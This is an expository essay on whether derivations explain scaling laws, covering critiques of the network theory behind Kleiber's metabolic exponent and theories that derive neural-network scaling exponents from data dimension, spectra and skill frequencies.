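In *Reassessing Woodward's account of explanation*, Saatsi and Pexton (2013) used this derivation to argue that an explanation need not cite causes. They argued that the derivation, like Woodward's for the charged wire, lets us answer what-if questions because it shows how the metabolic exponent depends on dimension. If all organisms were effectively two-dimensional, like flatworms, the exponent would be 2/3.

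But nobody can change the dimension of living things to see how the exponent changes. A single animal or species doesn't even have such an exponent, because Kleiber's law describes a pattern across many species. Saatsi and Pexton concluded that dimension explains the exponent without causing it, and that a separate, causal explanation accounts for how evolution produced such networks.

Saatsi and Pexton defended the idea with an example about gas. Suppose that many containers each hold one mole of gas at 10 degrees Celsius. Their volumes are inversely proportional to their pressures, and the ideal gas law seems to explain why. But if some of the containers are rigid, changing the pressure in them would not change their volume. On a strictly causal account, the gas law would then not explain the pattern, which they found counterintuitive. They admitted that their alternative has a drawback.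 It still needs causes to explain why a particular pendulum has the length it has, so they had to account for regularities and single facts differently.

Saatsi and Pexton called the network model a "significant potential explanation" and said they had not chosen it as "uncontroversial or universally accepted". Even its prediction of an exponent of 2/3 for flat organisms is unconfirmed. Clarke collected the few relevant measurements and found exponents of 0.72 and 0.75 for two species of flatworm, and about 1 for bryozoans, colonies of tiny connected animals, when they grew as flat sheets. None of these is close to 2/3. This is a weak test, though, because the flatworm studies compared individuals within a species, whereas the derivation concerns differences between species. Flatworms also have some thickness and no circulatory system.

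### Did the premises yield the exponent?

A conclusion can match the data without following from the premises. *Re-examination of the "3/4-law" of Metabolism* (Dodds, Rothman and Weitz, 2001) checked the energy calculation in the 1997 paper and found errors. For smoothly flowing blood, minimizing the energy loss gives an exponent of 1. The minimization also allows the branching ratio to vary from level to level, so it doesn't prove that the network has the same pattern throughout. For pulsing blood, the published equations contradicted one another and implied vessel walls of negative thickness. A reasonable correction gave an exponent of 6/7.

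Savage and colleagues were much more sympathetic to the theory, but they agreed that energy minimization does not make the branching ratio constant, and they listed a constant ratio as a separate assumption. They kept the argument about reflected pulses, which does give the radius ratio for large vessels. Dodds and colleagues accepted that assuming a suitable network, rather than deriving it, could still give 3/4, and noted good evidence that real blood systems look roughly fractal. They also doubted that resting metabolism is proportional to the number of capillaries, because not all capillaries deliver oxygen at rest.

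Other theorists had derived 3/4 from the strength of limbs, or by treating metabolism as a surface law in four dimensions. Jayanth Banavar and colleagues proposed a simpler network theory that produces the same formula, $d/(d+1)$. Finding an exponent of 3/4 in mammals, or even 2/3 in flat animals, would therefore not show which of the two network theories was right.

When two other critics, Kozłowski and Konarzewski, called the model mathematically incorrect in 2004, Brown, West and Enquist, who had proposed it, replied that the critics had misread the paper, misrepresented the model and made serious mistakes.

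### Two thirds or three quarters?

Meanwhile, the exponent's value was in dispute. Dodds and colleagues reanalyzed the classic data with 2/3 as the null hypothesis. In their largest mammal dataset, which covered 391 species, the exponent depended on which species they included.

| Mammals included | Species | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 kilogram | 276 | 0.66 |
| Up to 10 kilograms | 357 | 0.67 |
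| Up to 100 kilograms | 381 | 0.70 |
| All | 391 | 0.71 |
| Only those above 10 kilograms | 34 | 0.88 |

For mammals up to 10 kilograms, the data were consistent with an exponent of 2/3 and clearly ruled out 3/4. The same was true of 398 species of birds, with an exponent of 0.66. For Kleiber's 13 mammals, the exponent was 0.74 overall, but 0.67 for the five lightest and 0.75 for the eight heaviest.

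Some of the older support for a steeper slope was not independent evidence. Samuel Brody's influential 1945 list of 67 mammals included 32 artificial points, most of which he had calculated from earlier formulas. In 1960, Axel Hemmingsen, whom biologists often cited for the law's universality, drew a line for his mammals using the slope that Kleiber and Brody had already established instead of fitting his own. Dodds and colleagues found no convincing evidence for any single exponent, and they did not want to replace a 3/4 law with a 2/3 law.

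White and Seymour (2003) argued for 2/3 in *Mammalian basal metabolic rate is proportional to body mass(2/3)*, using 619 species from 19 orders of mammals. They also averaged the species within each order so that large groups of close relatives would not dominate. Farrell-Gray (2005) reported that this gave 0.65, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.62 to 0.68. Savage and colleagues (2004) then defended 3/4 in *The predominance of quarter-power scaling in biology*. In a later review, *Allometric scaling of mammalian metabolism*, White and Seymour got 0.686 from measurements that met the strict conditions for a basal rate and 0.675 after adjusting for body temperature.

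Both sides fitted straight lines. Painter (2005), in *Data from necropsy studies and in vitro tissue studies*, found that the slope increased with mass in collections of 391 and 619 species, the same sizes as those in the two analyses favouring 2/3. If the relation is curved, no single exponent describes it at all masses, so the dispute over which exponent is correct has no answer.

### The exponent at finite size

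The derivation implies a curve. The sum in the derivation is proportional to its last term only in an infinitely large network, so 3/4 is exact only for an infinitely large animal. West, Brown and Enquist knew this and expected deviations in small mammals, but nobody calculated how large they should be until Savage and colleagues did eleven years later.

The small vessels turned out to matter most. In narrow vessels, friction wastes more energy than reflected pulses do, and the radius ratio that minimizes friction is $n^{-1/3}$ instead of $n^{-1/2}$. The branches then have a larger total cross-section than their parent, which slows the blood, and every level holds the same volume. If the last $s$ levels follow this rule, the total becomes

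$$V = Qv\left(s+1+n^{1/3}+\dots+n^{(m-s)/3}\right).$$

West, Brown and Enquist estimate that $s$ is 24 if vessels split in two. The smallest mammal would then have 25 levels and a human about 34, so most levels of the human network would follow the small-vessel rule. A network built entirely by that rule would give an exponent approaching 1.

To find the exponent that biologists should measure if the theory is right, Savage and colleagues simulated networks spanning the eight orders of magnitude in mass between a shrew and a whale, and fitted a straight line as biologists do. The slope was 0.81, not the 3/4 for which the theory is famous. It lay outside the 95 percent confidence interval of every exponent that researchers had measured for the basal metabolic rate of mammals.

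The direction of the curve was wrong as well. According to the formula, the slope should be steepest in the smallest animals and fall towards 3/4. In data on 626 mammals, Savage and colleagues found that it tended to rise with mass. Kolokotrones, Savage and colleagues (2010), in *Curvature in metabolic scaling*, confirmed this with a compilation of 637 species. They added a squared term to the usual straight line,

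$$\log_{10} B = b_0 + b_1\log_{10}M + b_2\,(\log_{10}M)^2,$$

and, for the 447 species with known body temperatures, a correction for temperature. The local exponent rose from 0.57 to 0.87 across the data. The table compares their fitted curve with the formula above, for $n=2$ and $s=24$, taking the smallest animal to be a three-gram shrew.

| Body mass | Local exponent from the derivation | Local exponent from the measured curve |
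|---|---|---|
| 3 grams | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| 300 grams | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 30 kilograms | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 300 kilograms | 0.77 | 0.86 |

The two agree near 30 kilograms and diverge on either side. Curvature also explains the long disagreement over the exponent. A straight line fitted to curved data has roughly the slope of the curve at the average logarithm of mass, so data sets with more large mammals give higher exponents. Kolokotrones and colleagues could use the curve and the spread of body masses in each of eight historical data sets to predict the exponent it had given.

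This curve is easy to miss because a straight line fits almost as well. The line accounted for 95.8 percent of the variation in metabolic rate, and adding the squared term raised this only to 96.1 percent. The difference matters for extrapolation. At 10 kilograms, the curve without the temperature correction gives about 15 watts. Extending a line of slope 3/4 from there to a 3.7-tonne elephant gives about 1,200 watts, while the curve gives about 2,700. Kolokotrones and colleagues had left the elephant out of the fit, and the curve predicted its metabolic rate well.

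A fitted curve isn't guaranteed to hold beyond its data either. Their curve reaches a slope of 1 at about 100 tonnes, beyond which a one percent increase in mass would require more than a one percent increase in power. They suggested that this might limit the size of animals, since the blue whale weighs about that much. But the temperature-corrected data stop at around half a tonne, and they acknowledged that the slope's continuing rise might reflect a lack of data on large animals.

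### Repairs and replies

Kolokotrones and colleagues kept the network theory but tried moving the point where large-vessel branching switches to small-vessel branching. Placing it a fixed number of levels from the heart, instead of from the capillaries, made the curve bend the right way but hardly improved the fit. Placing it a fixed fraction of the way along the network gave a fit nearly as good as the squared term's. But nobody had derived that placement from the physics of blood flow, and Kolokotrones and colleagues said a more detailed energy calculation was needed to determine whether it was realistic.

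The original theorists had also revised their expectations. The 1997 paper implied a steeper slope in small mammals. West and Brown (2005), in *The origin of allometric scaling laws in biology from genomes to ecosystems*, argued that small mammals lose more energy in their vessels and that their slope should fall below 3/4. Clarke points out that this is the opposite of the first prediction and matches the data. The revised physics may be right, but analyses showing shallower slopes in small mammals had already been published, so the match is weak evidence for it.

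Clarke is nevertheless more favourable to the theory than most of its critics. He finds the curvature mainly in mammals lighter than 150 grams, and tentatively attributes it to the difficulty of keeping a small body warm. For 279 heavier species he gets an exponent of 0.75. This supports Kleiber's number but doesn't quite support the derivation, because the finite-size formula gives a slope of about 0.80 between 150 grams and five tonnes, nearly three of Clarke's standard errors above his estimate. He also finds no curvature in birds, reptiles or fish, which counts against explaining the mammals' curve by a general property of vessel networks, as Kolokotrones and colleagues tried to do.

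Defenders argue more convincingly that the prediction should be tested against the energy animals use in the wild. Animals spend little time fasting at rest, and natural selection should have shaped their blood vessels for ordinary life. Using this measure, Clarke gets an exponent of 0.82 from 76 mammal species, close to the finite-size prediction. But the same measure gives 0.66 for birds and 0.89 for reptiles, so the prediction fits mammals but not animals in general.

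A biologist can still use the derivation to work out how changing the dimension or the branching rule would change the exponent of the modelled network. But knowing this did not reveal where real mammals would depart from 3/4. Although the derivation becomes exact as size increases, the law is unreliable even for the largest animals, because the slope of the measured curve passes 3/4 at around four kilograms and keeps rising.

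### Organisms without vessels

Saatsi and Pexton noted claims that Kleiber's law extends over 21 orders of magnitude in mass. Mammals cover only eight, so a range that wide must include microbes. In 2010, John DeLong, Jordan Okie and colleagues, including James Brown of the original trio, tested the law on prokaryotes (bacteria and similar cells without a nucleus), protists (single cells with a nucleus) and small aquatic animals. Their study covers 167 species in an active, fed state and 188 in an inactive or starved state, across about 16 orders of magnitude in mass. It is also a chapter of Okie (2011), *Allometric scaling and metabolic ecology of microorganisms and major evolutionary transitions*.

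A single power law accounted for most of the variation in each state, but separate lines for the three groups fitted significantly better. The exponents were 1.7 to 2.0 for prokaryotes, 1.0 to 1.1 for protists and 0.76 to 0.79 for animals. DeLong and colleagues proposed a different constraint for each group. Larger bacteria have more genes and so can run more kinds of chemical reactions. Larger protists have room for more mitochondria, the structures that release energy inside the cell. Animals have to transport supplies over longer distances. The first two explanations were hypotheses that fitted some other data, but DeLong and colleagues did not test them directly.

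The figure for prokaryotes is the least secure. *Life's Energy and Information* points out that researchers usually measure the metabolism of a mass of bacteria without measuring the cells, and that the cell sizes came from other sources. The fitting method can also inflate the exponent. DeLong and colleagues fitted a line whose slope is the spread of log metabolic rate divided by the spread of log mass. They calculated each cell's rate by multiplying a rate per gram by the cell's mass, so random variation in the rate per gram can push the slope above 1 even if cell size has no effect on the rate per gram. Clarke reports exponents of 1.28 for 165 kinds of prokaryote and 1.00 for 103 kinds of protist, which are well below 2 but still far from 3/4.

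None of this refutes the derivation, because it assumes capillaries and bacteria have none. Anyone who checked the premises could have seen that they did not cover single cells, even though the straight line across all life suggested otherwise. The premises also exclude animals without a circulatory system, whose exponents are higher than the derived one. Clarke lists 0.92 for sponges and for the group that includes jellyfish and corals, and 0.97 for comb jellies, although the sponge figure rests on three species. Animals with some kind of circulation mostly fall between 0.6 and 0.8, even when their vessels look nothing like a mammal's. Insects have an exponent of 0.82, marine worms called polychaetes 0.61, and crabs and their relatives 0.69. Delivery networks therefore probably help make metabolism grow more slowly than mass, but the exponent varies too much between groups for the derived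 value to replace measurement in an unstudied group.

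## Does the geometry of the data set the exponent?

West, Brown and Enquist derived Kleiber's exponent from the number of dimensions that blood vessels fill, and the best-known derivation of a neural scaling exponent starts from the number of dimensions of the data. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, but nearly all such lists look like static. Real photographs form a much smaller set, and if 17 numbers are enough to say where in that set a photograph lies, the set's intrinsic dimension is 17. Mathematicians call a smooth set of this kind a manifold. A curled sheet of paper is a two-dimensional manifold in three-dimensional space.

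Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, proposed that a network maps its inputs onto the data manifold and uses extra parameters to divide it into smaller cells. The exponent then depends on how fast the cells shrink as the number of parameters grows.

### From cells to an exponent

Suppose a network has to reproduce a smooth function on a $d$-dimensional cube with sides of length one. Cutting the cube into cells of width $s$ gives $s^{-d}$ cells. If a network with $N$ parameters can adjust about $N$ cells independently, then

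$$s = N^{-1/d}.$$

Halving the width takes $2^d$ times as many parameters, which is four times as many in two dimensions and about a million times as many in twenty.

Inside each cell, the network approximates the function with a flat piece. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero, and these networks produce functions made entirely of flat pieces. A smooth curve departs from its tangent by an amount that grows as the square of the distance, so the error in a cell is proportional to $s^2$. The loss is the average squared error, which gives

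$$L \propto (s^2)^2 = N^{-4/d}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{4}{d}.$$

Cross-entropy has the same exponent because, when errors in the predicted probabilities are small, its excess over the floor also grows as the square of those errors. The derivation therefore applies to this excess, the reducible loss.

This is the loss of a well-chosen grid, but a network may do better. If the function is a sum of separate functions of separate inputs, the network can learn each one separately, and only the largest of their dimensions sets the exponent. Sharma and Kaplan therefore expected $\alpha$ to be at least $4/d$, with equality for functions that have no such structure. They presented the step from grids to trained networks as a conjecture.

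### Data with an adjustable dimension

Sharma and Kaplan tested this on artificial data. A randomly initialized network, the teacher, computed a function of between 2 and 19 inputs, and networks of various sizes, the students, were trained to imitate it from unlimited examples. They estimated the exponent from the students' losses and the dimension from the students' activations, the numbers that a network's last hidden layer produces for each input. For each of 12,000 lists of activations, they measured the distances to its two nearest neighbors. On a $d$-dimensional manifold, the second distance is more than $\mu$ times the first for a fraction $\mu^{-d}$ of the points, so $d$ can be estimated from the distribution of these ratios.

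The measured dimension was usually close to $4/\alpha$. With 12 inputs they were 10.5 and 10.0, and with 19 inputs they were 13.7 and 13.3. Two other predictions held. The exponent became $2p/d$ when the loss was the error raised to a power $p$ instead of squared. When the teacher was the sum of a three-input function and a separate six-input function, the exponent was roughly that of the six-input function alone, although the measured dimension was about the sum of the two functions' dimensions.

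This is good evidence of an explanation by Woodward's standard, because the exponent changed when the experimenters changed the number of inputs. The intervention also shows that $\alpha$ depends on $d$ rather than the reverse, which a one-to-one formula between them can't show.

The agreement is weaker if you use the number of inputs instead of the measured dimension. With nineteen inputs, the predicted exponent is 0.21, but the students' exponent was 0.30. Sharma and Kaplan suspected that random teachers do not make full use of their inputs and that their method of measuring dimension underestimates high values. Selecting the most nonlinear teachers partly reduced the discrepancy. Still, the close match relies on a dimension measured inside the same trained networks whose losses supplied the exponent, so someone who knew only how the data were made would have predicted the exponent less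 well.

The theory also did badly in low dimensions, where it should have been easiest to apply. With two inputs, the measured dimension was 1.9 but $4/\alpha$ was 3.9, so $\alpha$ was about half the predicted minimum. *Symmetry without a manifold* (Kam, Bessafi and Cadet, 2026) cites a one-dimensional problem for which other researchers measured an exponent of 1 when the theory predicted 4. A likely reason is that the predicted minimum depends on training finding a network as good as the grid. In low dimensions the grid becomes extremely accurate, and training may not find a network that matches it.

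Particle physics offers a cleaner case because the data's intrinsic dimension is known before training. *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026) studies networks that replace slow calculations of amplitudes, the quantities that determine how likely a particle interaction is. The intrinsic dimension equals the number of degrees of freedom in the interaction, and the geometric lower bound on the exponent held in practice.

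The evidence for natural images is mixed. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, Sharma and Kaplan measured a dimension of 17.0, close to their value of 17.8 for $4/\alpha$. Their networks had only about 5,400 to 70,000 parameters, a thirteenfold range. More powerful networks had an exponent of about 0.5 and a dimension of about 8, which also fits the formula, although these figures come from separate studies. Trends on three other image collections were less clear.

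### The dimension of text

Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.076 for language models implies a dimension of about 53. Sharma and Kaplan measured a dimension of at least 90 in the 117-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2, using the last token of each of 10,000 texts. Activations from the first attention layer gave 50 to 80, a range that includes 53, but Sharma and Kaplan declined to use them because only the final layer captures what the model uses to predict a single token. Within one passage of 1,024 tokens, the dimension was only about 7, so text may not have a single dimension.

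A dimension of 90 requires an exponent of at least 0.044. The exponent of 0.076 satisfies this bound, but so would almost any steeper slope, so the test is weak. The bound is also too loose for a forecast. If a model grows from 16 billion parameters to 10 trillion, an exponent of 0.044 leaves 75 percent of the loss that the power law describes, while 0.076 leaves 61 percent.

The figure of 53 is itself doubtful, because Kaplan and colleagues fitted a law with no floor, while the derivation describes only the loss above the floor. The Chinchilla formula has a floor, and its exponent of 0.34 implies a dimension of about 12, which is much further from 90. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) makes the same comparison using a different formula, $d = 2/\alpha$, and gets 26 from the older law and 5.7 from Chinchilla. It attributes the difference to the older models having had too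 little training. That may be part of the reason, but a law without a floor would give a small exponent even for perfectly trained models, because the floor flattens the slope of the total loss as models grow. *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (2026) argues that with a floor of realistic size, the Chinchilla exponent governs performance only on relatively small datasets.

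Newer measurements of the dimension are much lower. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports 15 to 22 for models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) reports 20 to 25 for the paths that models' internal states follow during reasoning. The theory requires an exponent of at least 0.18 for a dimension of 22 and at least 0.27 for a dimension of 15. Chinchilla's exponent meets this requirement, but the older one does not, even though the theory was tested on the older law.

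Part of the trouble is how the dimension is measured. Sharma and Kaplan tested their method on artificial shapes of known dimension and found it fairly accurate up to about 20, but less reliable above that and usually too low. It becomes less reliable because the distances to neighbouring points grow more alike as the dimension rises. The second-nearest neighbour is typically 41 percent farther away than the nearest in two dimensions but only 0.8 percent farther in 90, so small irregularities in the data can hide the difference.

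Researchers can therefore measure $d$ without fitting a loss curve, but their estimates for text differ by more than a factor of four. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) measured the dimension layer by layer in language models that send each token through only some of their parameters. Its theory has a constant that can be inferred from how loss falls with either model size or data, and the two values differed slightly. The runs that varied the amount of data used 50,000 to 800,000 tokens, less than a millionth of Chinchilla's training data. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) propose their own theory based on statistics of text and say that no earlier theory predicts the exponents of any modern language model on natural text.

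For some data the dimension does not exist. Kam and colleagues trained small networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a prime. The exact solution places the numbers symmetrically, so every point has the same distances to its neighbours. The neighbour method needs variation in those distances, so it cannot estimate a dimension. Adding noise lets the method produce an estimate, but the estimate depends on the amount of noise. In one trained network, the method gave a dimension of 68 for points in a 64-dimensional space.

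In these networks, which were trained on modular addition, the loss fell exponentially with the width of the hidden layer rather than as a power law. An exponential curve explained at least 98 percent of the variation, compared with at most 91 percent for a power law with a floor. The rate depended mainly on weight decay, a training setting that keeps parameters small. Changing weight decay changed the rate by a factor of 47, while changing the prime modulus, given enough data, changed it by a factor of 1.10. Modular addition is very different from ordinary text, but this result shows that training can matter more than the data, even in determining the form of the scaling law.

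### Would a larger network see the same dimension?

Extrapolating with $4/d$ requires $d$ to stay the same as networks grow. In the student networks and on CIFAR-10, the measured dimension rose by about 10 percent from the smallest network to the largest. *Latent Semantic Manifolds* reports that the dimension was roughly constant in language models up to 1.5 billion parameters, but that it may rise in much larger ones.

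Sharma and Kaplan described how $d$ could rise. The manifold might be shaped like a pancake, broad in some directions and thin in others. Cells wider than the pancake's thickness divide it as if it were a flat sheet, with $d=2$ and $\alpha=2$. Once the cells are narrower than the thickness, reducing the loss further requires dividing the thickness too, so $d$ becomes 3 and $\alpha$ falls to 4/3. We can't tell from a small network how many thin directions remain.

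They also gave a reason to expect power laws to last. In a high-dimensional space, a huge increase in parameters barely changes the width of the cells, and performance should change smoothly when the width does. With $d=53$, going from 16 billion parameters to 10 trillion makes the cells only about 11 percent narrower. If this is right, a forecast over a very large range of parameter counts covers only a small change in cell width, which is a reason for confidence that a fitted curve alone doesn't provide.

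But the same arithmetic undermines the derivation, which assumes cells so small that the function is almost flat inside each one. A 53-dimensional cube divided among 16 billion cells has only about 1.6 cells along each side, and cutting every side in two would take $9\times10^{15}$ parameters. If $d$ is 53 or 90, nobody has trained a network near the regime the derivation assumes, unless the function is very simple. If $d$ is 12, there are about seven cells to a side at 16 billion parameters and twelve at 10 trillion. The assumption is then more plausible, but the reassurance about resolution is weaker.

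Sharma and Kaplan tested the prediction that the logarithm of the largest network obeying the power law grows in proportion to $d$, and their student networks matched it. However, they defined the end of the power law as the size at which the loss reached 0.006, an arbitrary substitute for a loss floor, and for teachers with few inputs they found that size by extrapolating the power law. Any power law with $\alpha=4/d$ reaches a fixed loss at a size whose logarithm grows with $d$, so this result mostly restates the exponent. In a second version of the test, they used the point where the measured curves stopped being straight, and tentatively attributed those breaks to training failures.

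### Limits of resolution and limits of variance

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extended the geometric argument to data and separated it from a simpler source of power laws. When a network has plenty of parameters, its error on a new example depends on that example's distance from the nearest training example. With $D$ examples on a $d$-dimensional manifold, that distance shrinks as $D^{-1/d}$, so the exponent for data is also about $4/d$. Bahri and colleagues call scaling resolution-limited when the loss is high because there are too few parameters or examples to cover the manifold finely.

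Scaling is variance-limited when one resource is fixed and the other is already very large. The loss then approaches a plateau set by the fixed resource, and the rate at which the remaining gap closes can be derived. A network trained on a random sample differs slightly from the one that unlimited data would give. These differences cancel on average, so the remaining effect on the loss is proportional to their variance, and the variance of an average over $D$ examples shrinks as $1/D$. The exponent is therefore 1 for any dataset and network design, provided that the limit exists and is smooth. A similar argument gives an exponent of 1 for the width of a very wide network. Bahri and colleagues confirmed both exponents on several image datasets and network designs, using networks of about a thousand parameters to test the data exponent and datasets of about a hundred examples to test the width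 exponent.

The variance-limited exponent is much better justified, since it requires no measurement of the data and becomes more accurate as scale grows. But it describes only the final approach to a plateau. Language models have exponents well below 1, and Bahri and colleagues regard the resolution-limited regime as closer to how developers train networks in practice.

Both ideas are easy to apply backwards, from a fitted exponent to its supposed cause. In *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space*, Wadell, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula, with corrections for imperfect training settings, to 138 models trained on descriptions of molecules. From a data exponent of about 0.54 they inferred that their molecules lie on a manifold of dimension 7.4 or more, and suggested that the data covered it poorly. They did not measure the dimension separately,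 so 7.4 is just 4 divided by 0.54. They also took their size exponent of about 1 as a sign of variance-limited scaling. But the theory's exponent of 1 is for width, and the number of parameters in a deep network grows as the square of its width, so the exponent for parameters should be one half.

Bahri and colleagues' interventions on real images are more informative. Merging the hundred categories of CIFAR-100 into broader ones had no visible effect on the data exponent, while adding noise to the pixels of CIFAR-10 and switching datasets both had strong effects. These results support the claim that the exponent depends more on the inputs than on the labels the network is trained to predict. They are also a reason not to assume that an exponent will stay the same when a developer runs out of one kind of text and starts adding another. Widening the network also raised the exponent, up to a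 critical width.

### The spectrum of the data

A related derivation starts from how much the data vary in different directions. Take a large collection of examples and find the direction in which they vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. The list of variances, from largest to smallest, is the spectrum. Suppose that it follows a power law, with the $i$th variance equal to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that a model with $N$ parameters captures the first $N$ directions. The variance it misses is

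$$\sum_{i>N} i^{-(1+\alpha)} \approx \frac{N^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha=1$, capturing 100 directions leaves a loss of about 0.01, and capturing 1,000 leaves about 0.001. The spectrum therefore sets the exponent of the loss. On this view, scaling laws depend more on the data than on the network. Any sufficiently flexible network learns the same features in order of importance, and a larger model or a longer training run learns more of them.

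This connects with the geometric account because smoothness limits how slowly a spectrum can fall. Bahri and colleagues used a known theorem that the variances of suitably smooth features on a $d$-dimensional manifold fall at least as fast as $i^{-(1+t/d)}$, where $t$ measures the smoothness. If they fall no faster than this, $\alpha$ is $t/d$, which is again inversely proportional to the dimension.

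A spectrum can be measured without a loss curve. In *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022) measured the spectra of CIFAR-10 and Wikipedia articles, and found approximate power laws that began at about the tenth direction and continued for a few orders of magnitude. They represented the text using GPT-2's embedding table, which has 768 numbers per token, so the text spectrum came partly from a trained model and could not extend past 768 directions. Passing the CIFAR-10 images through a layer of random ReLUs extended the power law beyond the original 3,072 directions and slightly lowered its exponent. The spectrum therefore depends on the representation as well as the data.

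A power-law spectrum also does not guarantee a power-law loss. Maloney and colleagues passed artificial data through a random ReLU layer, and the spectrum extended as it had for photographs, but the loss stopped improving once the number of examples passed the number of input dimensions. For handwritten sevens and nines with 784 pixels each, the loss kept falling well past 784 examples. The extra directions appeared in both cases, but in the artificial data they were unrelated to the target. Predicting an exponent from a spectrum therefore also requires showing that the directions matter for the task.

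### Where the spectrum ends

Maloney and colleagues then solved a model in which the power law has an end. Their data come from a latent space with $M$ independent directions. The learner sees $T$ examples through $N$ random features and fits a linear regression. With well-chosen regularization (a penalty on large weights) and no noise in the answers, the loss while $N$ and $T$ are below $M$ is approximately

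$$L \propto \left(\frac{1}{N}+\frac{1}{T}\right)^{\alpha} - \frac{1}{M^{\alpha}}.$$

When the number of features $N$ and the number of examples $T$ are both far below $M$, the loss follows a power law in whichever is smaller. If $N is unlimited, the loss drops rapidly to zero as $T$ reaches $M$. With noise, it falls as $1/T$ once $N$ and $T$ both exceed $M$. Language models have small exponents, so their loss would start falling faster once the power law ended.

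We can use the model to work out what would happen at a different scale, as well as with a different structure, because it includes $M$, the size at which its power law fails. But $M$ is hard to find in advance. Maloney and colleagues suggested that including it might improve fits to language models' losses, and left measuring it to experimentalists. Below $M$, the formula contains $M$ only as a constant. A fit with an adjustable floor would absorb that constant into the floor, which is already the least certain part of the Chinchilla formula.

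The intrinsic dimension does not predict where the power law ends either. In simulations, Maloney and colleagues found that it varied with $\alpha$ but not with $M$. Two datasets could have the same dimension and exponent, yet the power law could end a thousand times later in one than in the other, just as two charged wires of different lengths have nearly the same field close up.

### Features that change during training

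These solvable models keep the features fixed and train only how the network combines them. Very wide networks can behave this way, but ordinary networks change their features as they learn. Maloney and colleagues reasoned that feature learning is probably not essential to scaling laws, because their model produces power laws without it. That is a fair conclusion about whether power laws occur, but it doesn't extend to the value of the exponent, since Bahri and colleagues found that learned features gave noticeably better scaling than random ones.

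*How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) derives when feature learning should change the exponent. A task is easy if the network's initial features can express the target using weights of finite total size, and hard if they cannot. Feature learning does not change the exponent on easy tasks, but on hard tasks it can make the loss fall faster with training time and with compute. Two networks trained on the same data can therefore have different exponents if only one of them learns features.

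In many of its experiments with deep networks, the spectrum of the initial features, which is available before training, still predicted the loss accurately. If that held for language models, developers could check an important premise without an expensive training run. To apply the method to text, however, they would have to establish how hard next-token prediction is for a transformer's initial features, and whether that difficulty changes as the transformer grows.

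## Does the spread of tasks or neurons set the exponent?

Predicting text seems to require many separate abilities, such as recalling a capital city, closing a bracket or continuing a numbered list. If a network learns common abilities before rare ones, its loss can fall as a power law because the abilities it still lacks are needed less and less often. The exponent would then depend on how steeply frequency falls from the most common ability to the rarest, regardless of the data's dimension.

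### From frequencies to exponents

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, analysed about the simplest learner that behaves this way. Each example contains one feature, which determines the right answer. The learner memorizes every feature it meets and fails on all others. If feature $i$ has probability $\theta_i$, the expected error after $D$ examples is

$$\sum_i \theta_i\,(1-\theta_i)^D,$$

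because an error on feature $i$ requires the feature to come up now after missing all $D$ earlier examples.

Suppose that a feature's probability falls with its rank $i$ as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. After $D$ examples, the learner has probably seen every feature with a probability above about $1/D$, or roughly the first $D^{1/(1+\alpha)}$ features. The features beyond rank $n$ have a total probability proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$, so the error falls as $D^{-\alpha/(1+\alpha)}$.

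Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, applied this idea to neural networks. They conjectured that prediction breaks down into indivisible skills and pieces of knowledge, which they called quanta. A network either has a quantum or lacks it, learns the most useful ones first, and uses them with frequencies that follow a power law. If it has learned the first $n$, and each quantum lowers the loss equally wherever it applies, then

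$$L-E\;\propto\;\sum_{k>n}k^{-(1+\alpha)}\;\approx\;\frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}.$$

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, $n$ is proportional to $N$ and the size exponent is $\alpha$. For data, Michaud and colleagues assumed that a network needs a fixed number of relevant examples to learn a quantum. The rarest quantum it can learn then has a frequency proportional to $1/D$, so $n$ grows as $D^{1/(1+\alpha)}$ and the data exponent is

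$$\beta=\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}.$$

The data exponent is always smaller than $\alpha$. The next quantum requires as many parameters as the last one, but it is rarer, so finding enough examples of it takes more text.

Take $\alpha=1/3$, and suppose for illustration that each quantum takes 1,000 parameters and 100 examples to learn. A model with a billion parameters then has room for a million quanta. The millionth most common is needed once in about 360 million predictions, so learning it takes about 36 billion tokens. About 0.83 percent of predictions still need a quantum the model hasn't learned. Halving that share takes eight million quanta, and so eight billion parameters. The eight-millionth quantum is 16 times rarer than the millionth, so learning it takes 16 times as much data, or about 576 billion tokens. The exponents are therefore 1/3 for size and 1/4 for data. With 20,000 times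 the compute, they give a model about 70 times larger, a smaller increase than either Chinchilla fit gives.

The model predicts one exponent from the other, though not the value of $\alpha$ itself, and whether the prediction succeeds depends on which fit to the Chinchilla data is used. The published size exponent of 0.34 implies a data exponent of 0.25, fairly close to the published 0.28. The refitted size exponent of 0.35 implies 0.26, but the refitted data exponent is 0.37, about five standard errors higher. Michaud and colleagues noted that the published exponents were slightly closer to their formula than to the rival prediction that the two are equal. The refitted exponents are much closer to equality. Michaud and colleagues also compared exponents from many other studies and judged them too messy to settle the matter.

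### Tests on lists with known frequencies

To test the mechanism, Michaud and colleagues built a task from 500 subtasks and set their frequencies to follow a power law with $\alpha=0.4$. Each input was a string of 100 random bits with a label naming one subtask. The network had to report whether the three bits belonging to that subtask contained an odd number of ones. Networks with one hidden layer learned each subtask rather suddenly, roughly in order of frequency. The average loss still fell smoothly, so a smooth scaling curve can consist of many abrupt steps.

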